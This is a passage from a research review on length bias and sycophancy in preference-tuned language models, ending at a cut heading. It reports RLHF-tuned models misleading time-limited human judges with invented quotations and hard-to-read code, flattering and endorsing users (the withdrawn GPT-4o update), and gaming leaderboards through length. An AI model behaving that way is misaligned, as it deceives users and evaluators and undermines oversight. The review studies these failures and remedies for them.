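Fixing one bias can make another worse when tuning resumes. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more overconfident. They used four random seeds for each setting. Without the penalty, the model's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the harm rather than the tuning itself. The penalty did not change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

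The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, which strongly favored confident answers over hedged ones in tests by Fein and colleagues. This could explain why the policy became more confident when extra length no longer increased the reward.

Lamparth and colleagues also studied how length and sycophancy are linked in the answers of eight language models. If longer answers tend to be more sycophantic, or less, a penalty on length will also change how much the policy agrees with users. But the two traits can be linked without a common cause in human judgement. For example, agreeing with a user may take fewer words than explaining a correction.

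The result fits both main explanations. If length and confidence are separate biases, a policy penalized for exploiting one can still exploit the other. The same would happen if judges rely on surface cues in general, because the penalty removes one cue but not the reason judges rely on cues. To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would have to vary how well judges can check answers.

### Judges with three minutes

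*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied judges who had little time to check answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. The researchers tuned the models with PPO and asked people to judge answers from before and after tuning, without telling them which were which.

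The 35 judges in the reading task could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. At 238 words per minute, they could have read about 700 words, roughly a fifth of an average passage. The programming judges, ten students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

The reading experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In the programming experiment, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

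| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, people approved more answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 on programming. The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the models got wrong both before and after tuning, so the wrong answers had become more convincing.

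In the reading task, the tuned model invented more plausible quotations and argued more consistently for its wrong choice. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that judges wrote. The reading judges used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so less effort by the judges doesn't explain the difference.

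The experiment tested whether judges who can't check an answer go by how convincing it looks, as the surface-cue hypothesis requires. It didn't measure length bias or sycophancy, and the judges had stated no opinion for the model to agree with. Lang and colleagues call it the study most closely related to their own analysis of judges with a partial view.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training setup probably caused much of the effect. They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed that their tuned models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

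They read the code and found that the reward models in the reading task were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The policy received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and without that information the policy could do little except guess and argue persuasively.

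The programming setup had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues doubt that these problems explain most of the programming result.

They then corrected one experiment, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, using Llama 3.1 because the passages were too long for Llama 2. They also had the policy reason before answering and rewrote the prompts to describe a check that each quotation appeared in the passage. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen slightly during training while the reward rose. In the corrected setup, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

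A further run kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Restoring the fault did not bring back the original pattern, so the change of model or prompts must also have mattered. This conflicts with the statement by Chandna and colleagues that the missing text was entirely responsible. The run also doesn't show that the arguments had become honest. A policy that guesses between two options is right about half the time, and its arguments can become more persuasive without any change in accuracy.

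Only human judges could detect that kind of change, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They consider this clear in theory and say it has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that this experiment doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and they think it probably exaggerates the effect.

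Chandna and colleagues published the original team's reply alongside their critique. In it, the team said it had deliberately withheld the passage to imitate real judges, who can't check long articles in a few minutes. The team added that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that it had not used the training data, prompts or rewards to tell the model to deceive anyone. Chandna and colleagues had already objected that human judges in the earlier work that the design drew on had aids such as debates and verified quotations.

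The two sides also disagree about whether the paper disclosed that the reward model's inputs lacked the passage. The critique says it did not. An appendix to the original paper lists those inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy saw part of it. A reader could easily have assumed that both models received the passage.

The finding that people approved many more wrong answers from the tuned models still holds. But a reward model with no access to the evidence is much more limited than a person who has three minutes to look at it, so the size of the increase is a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary RLHF.

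### Which hypothesis fits best

The evidence suggests that length bias and sycophancy are separate biases in current reward models. Newer models often penalise wordiness in mathematics but still favour answers that agree with mistaken users. Removing a single direction corrects the penalty on wordiness but not the sycophancy.

This doesn't show what originally caused the biases. Developers curated the newer training data specifically to remove the preference for length, so the two biases would have stopped occurring together even if hurried judging had first caused both.

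The corrected reading experiment gives the surface-cue hypothesis some support, since accuracy improved greatly once the reward model could check arguments against the passage. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and programs, false approvals rose much less than with the flawed rewards. In the reading task, however, that reward ignored the written argument, so nothing trained the model to sound convincing. Neither experiment measured padding or agreement with the user. A direct test would have the same people compare padded answers with concise ones, and flattering answers with corrective ones, first with little time and then with ample time and reliable sources. If both preferences shrank together, a common cause would be much more likely.

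The concealment hypothesis has the least direct evidence. In the reading task, the passage was long but the arguments were short, so the experiment shows only that judges can miss errors when the source takes a lot of work to check. The planted-error test by Huang and colleagues comes closer to testing the hypothesis, because GPT-4o generally missed more errors in longer answers, but the test did not include flattery.

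## What deployed chat models show

Most training experiments on verbosity and sycophancy used small models. The chat models that companies release are much larger and have many millions of users, and they show both problems too. The causes are harder to trace in these models because companies change many things at once and publish few details.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The company later wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

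OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gave more detail about training and testing.

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

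The arithmetic of reward tilt makes this plausible. When a developer adds two signals together, their tilts add up too, in proportion to their weights:

$$\text{total tilt} = w_1 t_1 + w_2 t_2$$

Suppose the primary signal rewards corrections, with a tilt of −0.4, and user feedback rewards agreement, with a tilt of +0.6. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the combined tilt is −0.20, and light optimisation makes the model less sycophantic. Changing the weights to 0.5 each raises the combined tilt to +0.10, so the same optimisation makes the model more sycophantic even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's accounts don't include the actual weights or tilts.

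Users who give a thumbs-up have usually seen only one answer instead of comparing two, so they may not know what a franker reply would have looked like. They also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the people who write prompts also label the answers.

### Why OpenAI released it

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive reactions over the testers'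 doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In the first account, it had already said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction and would let users choose among several default personalities.

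The episode fits the theory that optimising for approval produces flattery, but it was not a controlled test. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without it and compare their sycophancy. It published no such comparison, and the rollback reversed all the changes together. Editing the system prompt also reduced much of the harm without retraining.

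The episode also does not show that ordinary preference pairs cause sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what made up its primary reward signal. If the signal came partly from annotators' choices between answers, those choices were restraining sycophancy in this case, and the new data from users was the problem. Neither account mentions answer length.

### How often models endorsed what users had done

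*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 widely used models. It used three sets of prompts: the 3,027 requests for advice that ELEPHANT also uses; 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong; and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as a plan to lie about when one had sent some documents.

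For the first and third sets, GPT-4o labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly endorsed the user's actions, explicitly disapproved of them, or did neither. The main measure leaves out the last group:

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{endorsed}}{\text{endorsed} + \text{disapproved}}$$

According to the abstract of the paper, published in *Science*, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. Readers have understood this figure in two ways. In a summary, the journal's editor described the models as nearly 50% more sycophantic than humans, while The Decoder, a news site, reported gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points above a human rate of 39%.

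The Decoder's reading is correct. For requests for advice, the counts in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) give endorsement rates of 39.1% for people and 77.2% to 94.3% for the models, with a model average of 87.4%. That average is about 48 percentage points above the human rate, or 2.2 times as high. A 49% relative increase would have put the average at about 58%, well below the lowest model rate.

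The same counts show where the difference comes from:

| Who replied | Endorsed | Disapproved | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.3% | 19.2% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| Average of 11 models | 25.0% | 3.2% | 71.8% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.3% | 5.0% | 76.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 1.8% | 78.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 3.9% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.0% | 3.2% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

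Models endorsed users about twice as often as people did and disapproved one-sixth as often. The headline endorsement rate counts only responses that either endorse or disapprove, so much of it reflects how rarely models criticise users. Mistral-7B, for example, endorsed users slightly less often than people did, but its endorsement rate was nearly double theirs because it so rarely disapproved.

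These shares are less reliable than the endorsement rate. Two annotators agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate endorsement from disapproval, but on 49% when they used all four of the study's labels. Most of their disagreements were between the two labels that the table combines as "neither", which reduces their effect on the shares. The human replies are also a selected group, since they came from professional columnists and highly rated Reddit comments.

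On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the author in 51% of cases on average when they had to answer with a one-word verdict. The human rate was zero because the researchers had chosen only posts with a verdict against the author. When Cheng and colleagues let the models reply freely to the same posts, the average endorsement rate was similar, at 56%, although the 56% figure again leaves out replies that took no clear side.

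On the statements about harmful actions, endorsement rates averaged 47% and ranged from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The abstract stresses that models gave endorsements more often than people did, even for deception and illegality, but the paper gives no human rate for these statements.

### Little sign of a steady trend

The counts also allow a comparison of GPT-5, from 2025, with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is several months older than the update that OpenAI withdrew. When the two models took a clear position on requests for advice, they endorsed users at almost the same rate, but GPT-5 took a clear position much more often and so endorsed users in twice as large a share of its replies. On harmful statements, GPT-5 gave explicit endorsements less often, in 4.4% of replies compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. It also explicitly disapproved less often, in 3.4% of replies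 compared with 7.0%, because it stayed neutral or endorsed only implicitly in 92% of them.

Whether GPT-5 is less sycophantic depends on the prompts and on how researchers treat neutral replies. Three Llama models from two generations all scored between 91% and 94% on requests for advice. The team finished its tests in August 2025, so none of these figures describes the models companies offer now.

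### What people thought of the agreeable answers

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four real disputes from Reddit. In one, a man told his siblings at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Reddit users had judged him to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o's reply had supported him. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version it had rewritten to reach the opposite verdict in the same style.

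In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. Its system prompt was an instruction to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

| Outcome, supportive reply against critical reply | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
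| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the live chat, people's belief that they were right changed by about one point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

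People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat and the first imagined study, they also trusted the supportive model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They did not seem to notice that the model was taking their side. In written comments, about 7% of participants described the supportive model as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical one.

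In one of the studies of imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. These participants rated it more highly, but being told this made no significant difference to how much the reply changed their judgement. A warmer, more human tone made no significant difference either. Labelling a text as AI-written may therefore do little to protect readers from flattery.

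These results are the best evidence that ordinary users reward agreement, and they match the positive reactions in OpenAI's A/B test. But the experiments compared approval with condemnation. The critical model in the live chat had instructions to find fault whatever the person had done, and the researchers had deliberately picked conflicts in which either side might have a point. Some participants may have rated the critical model lower because it was unfair to them. The experiments did not include a balanced reply, which might have done as well as the supportive one.

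Each participant also rated only one kind of reply, as a ChatGPT user does with the thumbs buttons. Annotators who see both kinds side by side might choose differently. In a study by Sharma and colleagues, crowdworkers who compared replies this way usually preferred a correction with an explanation, though they had no personal stake in the matter.

### Rankings that rewarded length and formatting

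Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of models based on votes by users who don't know which model wrote which answer. By 2024 some people wondered why small models such as GPT-4o-mini ranked above larger ones that seemed more capable. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which runs the site, recalculated the ranking with "style control", which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

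The method adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, the log-odds that model A beats model B become

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = s_A - s_B + \gamma\, z, \qquad z = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right)$$

where $s$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, but answers of 20 and 40 do not. The estimated advantage therefore depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, for reports as well as for short answers.

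LMSYS estimated a length effect of 0.249, while the effects of lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of $z$ raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. That is a modest effect on a single vote, but it moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
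|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus more than controlling for length did. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so controlling for one also removes part of the other's effect. A model's rank also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals', so a model that uses very little formatting can lose many votes even if each header or list has only a small effect.

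Ranks exaggerate small differences, since five of the six models in the table started tied for sixth place. The analysis also can't separate padding from substance. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer longer and more likely to be correct, and style control would count some of that benefit as an effect of length. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

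AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. After Dubois and colleagues corrected the test for length, the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024).

The higher correlation with Arena's ranking suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did. The corrected test may still have had a length bias, because Arena's ranking rewarded length when the correction came out in April 2024, four months before Arena introduced style control.

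Developers could still influence the corrected score by changing response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey instructions about length, then varied the target length. The model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29%, and at the best length it scored about as well as Mistral Medium.

### How rankings treat length now

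Arena, as the site is now called, still adjusts for style in its ranking of text models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, reported that the effects of style had stayed fairly stable. In 2026 the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the site's public data, and the maintainers added it.

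Search is an exception. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary formula for models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there. The entry gives no details of the difference. A correction fitted to ordinary chat may also be wrong for long research reports, which are closer to the output of a search model.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observes that newer models seem more emotionally expressive, and also adds each answer's emoji count and positivity to the site's style terms. It cautions that positive answers may also be better ones. A cheerful answer isn't necessarily sycophantic, so this correction can't remove a preference for agreement with the user.

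In May 2026, Arena began to correct for two further biases in votes cast partway through ordinary conversations. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the company that had produced the earlier replies had an advantage. In June it launched a separate ranking of agents, based on signs such as whether people download the resulting files rather than on votes alone. Scale AI, a data company, runs a competing ranking and describes its own form of style control in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

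### Causes that observation leaves mixed together

A developer can raise a model's position in a ranking by tuning it to voters' tastes. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then changed its rules and added the publicly released version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that relying heavily on one ranking encourages this kind of tuning without real progress. A researcher who sees only the answers might not be able to tell a product decision like Meta's from an accidental effect of preference training.

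System prompts can have an even larger effect. In the live-chat experiment, GPT-4o consistently endorsed users' actions under one prompt but not under the other, with no change in training. Companies' own apps give the model instructions that are absent when developers access it directly, as Cheng and colleagues did when they tested GPT-4o. People using ChatGPT at the time may therefore have encountered more or less sycophancy than the study measured.

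Users' habits change as well. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Requests for such advice invite reassurance, so users could see more sycophancy even from a model that had not changed. Answers may also grow longer because people ask for longer documents.

Companies could separate these causes much better than outsiders can. They could run saved copies from each stage of training on the same prompts, with and without the system prompt, and publish the length and sycophancy of the answers. To measure the effect of user feedback, they could train two copies of a model that differ only in their use of that feedback and randomly assign users to them. They would also need to track what users did after taking the advice, because users' immediate ratings are part of what the experiment would be testing.

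## Trials of remedies for length and agreement bias

Researchers have tried correcting length bias in the reward model, in the training objective and in the test that measures the result. The corrected models usually write shorter answers that AI judges rate at least as highly as the original models' answers. Agreement bias is harder to correct because users are often right, so a remedy must distinguish their false beliefs from their true ones. Nearly all of these trials used short answers.

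### Separating length from quality in the reward model

The simplest correction lowers the reward by a fixed amount for each token in the answer. Someone has to choose the amount, and the method assumes that the bias is equally strong at every length. Other methods try to learn which part of the reward comes from length.

ODIN, a method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), gives the reward model two outputs and trains their sum to predict people's choices. It also trains one output to correlate with length as strongly as possible and the other as weakly as possible. The developer then discards the length output and tunes the policy on the other.

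ODIN measures the link between score and length by Pearson correlation, which captures only linear relationships. A score can therefore be uncorrelated with length and still be higher for medium-length answers than for short or very long ones. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar when they tested ODIN with best-of-N. It chose fewer very long answers, but mostly replaced them with medium-length ones.

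Shen and colleagues used two separate models in a method called product of experts. A main reward model with 7 billion parameters trains alongside a "bias-only" model with 560 million, and the method multiplies their scores to predict which answer people chose:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{m_1 b_1}{m_1 b_1 + m_2 b_2}$$

Here $m$ is the main model's score for an answer and $b$ is the bias-only model's score, both positive. If people chose the longer answer and the bias-only model already scores it much higher than the shorter one, the product of $m$ and $b$ fits the choice well, and the main model has little left to learn from that pair. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model.

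Two design choices steer the small model towards length. It has a higher learning rate, which tends to favour simple patterns, and the researchers add random noise to its representation of each token, which blurs the meaning of the text but doesn't change the number of tokens.

PPO lengthened the Alpaca policy's answers from an average of 513 to 689 with an ordinary reward model, but only to 586 with the corrected one. These lengths are probably in characters, since the output limit was 512 tokens. The LLaMA and BLOOMZ policies' answers grew much less with ordinary reward models, and the corrected ones cut that growth by at least half. In a small sample of comparisons, people preferred the answers of the Alpaca policy trained with the corrected reward model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

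With Shen and colleagues' method, the correlation between length and reward fell only modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. They acknowledge that the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it.

The bias-only model learned to favour length, since a policy tuned on it alone wrote answers almost as long as the ordinary policy's (684). It probably learned other things too, because in the BLOOMZ version it predicted 66.7% of people's choices, nearly as many as the main model's 67.5%. Always picking the longer answer would have been right only about 58% of the time on the closely related data that Zhao and colleagues used. The method discourages the main model from learning whatever the bias-only model has already learned, which may include real signs of quality.

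### Fitting the bias as a curve

Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming a straight line. Their method, FiMi-RM, first trains an ordinary reward model and leaves its length bias in place. A small network then learns to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone, which produces the flattening curve described earlier. In the last stage, the reward model trains again to fit people's choices while reducing its correlation with the curve:

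$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \left|\rho\big(r(x,y),\, f(\ell)\big)\right|$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, $f(\ell)$ is the network's prediction for an answer of length $\ell$, and $\rho$ is their correlation. Since the bias changes as the reward model learns, the two models take turns training for eight steps each. The reward model learns to remove whatever link with length the small network still detects.

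The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's conversations and compared four versions. They then had each version label 8,000 further pairs and tuned a policy on those labels with DPO. GPT-4 compared the tuned policy's answers with those of the model before preference tuning, and the win rates include a correction for length. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Average tokens after DPO | Corrected win rate after DPO |
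|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

FiMi-RM also produced the shortest answers and the highest corrected win rate with Gemma2-9B, but it beat the uncorrected version by only about two points. Tuned policies scored slightly higher on tests of conversation and instruction following, so the shorter answers came with no obvious loss of ability. With best-of-8 instead of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN yielded shorter answers than FiMi-RM (115 tokens against 125) but a slightly lower win rate. No people judged the tuned policies' answers in any of these comparisons.

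### How much of the link with length should go

Zhao and colleagues treat the more equal accuracy in the table as a sign that FiMi-RM has discarded a shortcut. But even a perfect judge would have unequal accuracy if people sometimes choose the worse answer. Suppose people pick the better answer 75% of the time, whatever its length. For the longer answer to win 58% of pairs, as it does in these data, it must be better in 66% of them. A perfect judge would then agree with people in 85% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and 61% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. The gap is almost the same for the uncorrected reward model, which scores 81% and 57%.

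We therefore can't tell from the gap in accuracy how much of the link with length is bias. The higher win rates after tuning are better evidence that FiMi-RM removed something harmful, although they depend on GPT-4 as the judge and on the correction for length.

Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the right correlation between reward and length is zero. People often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and some explicitly ask for detail. A reward model trained to ignore length may undervalue thoroughness, which would make the policy's answers too short, as the length restraint in *How2Everything* may have done.

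The right length also depends on the request. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. Such a method could in principle reward detail when someone asks for a full report and brevity when they ask for the capital of a country.

### A length term in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues changed its objective. They added a cost of $\alpha$ for every token and repeated the usual derivation, which gives

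$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha\,|y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The term with $Z(x)$ cancels when the formula compares two answers, as in ordinary DPO, but the lengths remain. Let $u_w$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred answer $y_w$, and $u_l$ the same logarithm for the rejected answer $y_l$. With $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, the loss on one pair is

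$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(u_w - u_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and ordinary DPO gives each choice a probability of 50%. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer. The length term alone then raises the probability to 62%. Because length already explains part of the choice, the pair's weight in the policy update falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the probability is 38% and the weight is 0.62, so the policy learns more from a preference for the shorter answer.

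Park and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit summaries, the two datasets on which ordinary DPO had roughly doubled the length of answers. With the length term, answers still grew slightly but stayed much closer to the starting model's length. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. The length term slightly raised the win rate on conversations and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

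A developer can also restrain length by raising $\beta$, which penalizes all drift from the starting model more heavily. Park and colleagues compared this with the length term at about the same answer length. The policies with the length term had win rates close to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries, and had drifted further from the starting model. The stronger drift penalty evidently prevented useful changes as well as extra length.

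Other variants change how DPO sums its implicit reward over tokens. According to Zhao and colleagues, SamPO (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) normalises this sum per token. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) also divides by length, and does not use a reference model.

### Correcting the test instead of the model

A developer who chooses between models using a length-biased test will tend to choose the wordier one, even after correcting the reward. Dubois and colleagues dealt with this in AlpacaEval by fitting a regression to the AI judge's choices. It predicts the log-odds that a model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on the instruction $x$:

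$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the general difference in quality between the two models. The second is the effect of the difference in length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. In the third, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the two $\psi$ values measure how strongly difficulty affects each model. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

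Ignoring difficulty, suppose that the difference in quality is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term adds 0.46, so the predicted chance of winning is 66%. The corrected score leaves out that term, which lowers the chance to 55%.

The regression estimates a separate length effect for each model, so the correction doesn't simply deduct more from longer answers. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, it lowered the uncorrected version's win rate from 61.7% to 58.6%. It lowered FiMi-RM's win rate more, from 67.3% to 62.2%, although FiMi-RM's answers were much shorter.

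A model could exploit the correction by giving very short answers whenever it would have lost anyway, making its defeats look like an effect of length. Dubois and colleagues limited this by holding down the estimated length effect. Like Arena's style control, the correction can also wrongly treat the benefit of useful extra content as an effect of length.

### The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising

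For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues looked for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce. They proved that only one such policy exists. A developer can reach it by running ordinary RLHF after subtracting an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with the false belief.

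The size of the penalty follows from the two-group formula, in which $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers. Subtracting $\lambda$ from a reward multiplies the answer's weight by $e^{-k\lambda}$, so the average weight of agreeing answers falls to $m_1 e^{-k\lambda}$. Agreement stays at its starting level when this equals $m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{k} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

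If agreeing answers already have the lower average weight, tuning reduces agreement without help and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier Sydney example, where 30% of the starting model's answers agree and $k$ is 1, $m_1$ is 2.718 and $m_0$ is 1. The logarithm of 2.718 is 1, so the penalty is 1. It cancels the advantage of the agreeing answers, and agreement stays at 30% after tuning instead of rising to 54%.

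The smallest sufficient penalty can differ from the average gap in reward. In the variant where a tenth of the corrections earn 5 and the rest earn 0, agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average. The smallest sufficient penalty is 0.21 when $k$ is 0.2 and zero when $k$ is 1, because the corrections that earn 5 then dominate. A developer who changes the optimisation pressure $k$ therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

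Every agreeing answer to a prompt loses the same amount, so the relative probabilities among agreeing answers don't change, and neither do those among correcting answers. If RLHF has taught the policy to explain corrections more clearly, the policy still favours the clearer corrections.

Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a great deal of computation, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps average agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise or fall sharply on individual prompts. Suppose that half of prompts have a reward gap of 2 in favour of agreement, the other half have no gap, and 30% of starting answers agree in each half. With $k$ at 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

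The result is a proof, and nobody has yet tested the exact penalty in a full training run. Shapira and colleagues call the remedy theoretical and leave it to later work to measure whether a minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

The penalty also doesn't remove the starting model's sycophancy. In the Sydney example, three answers in ten still endorse the mistake. Yang and colleagues found that preference training often added little to existing sycophancy, and they recommend addressing it earlier, when choosing data for pretraining and instruction tuning.

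### When the detector misses some agreement

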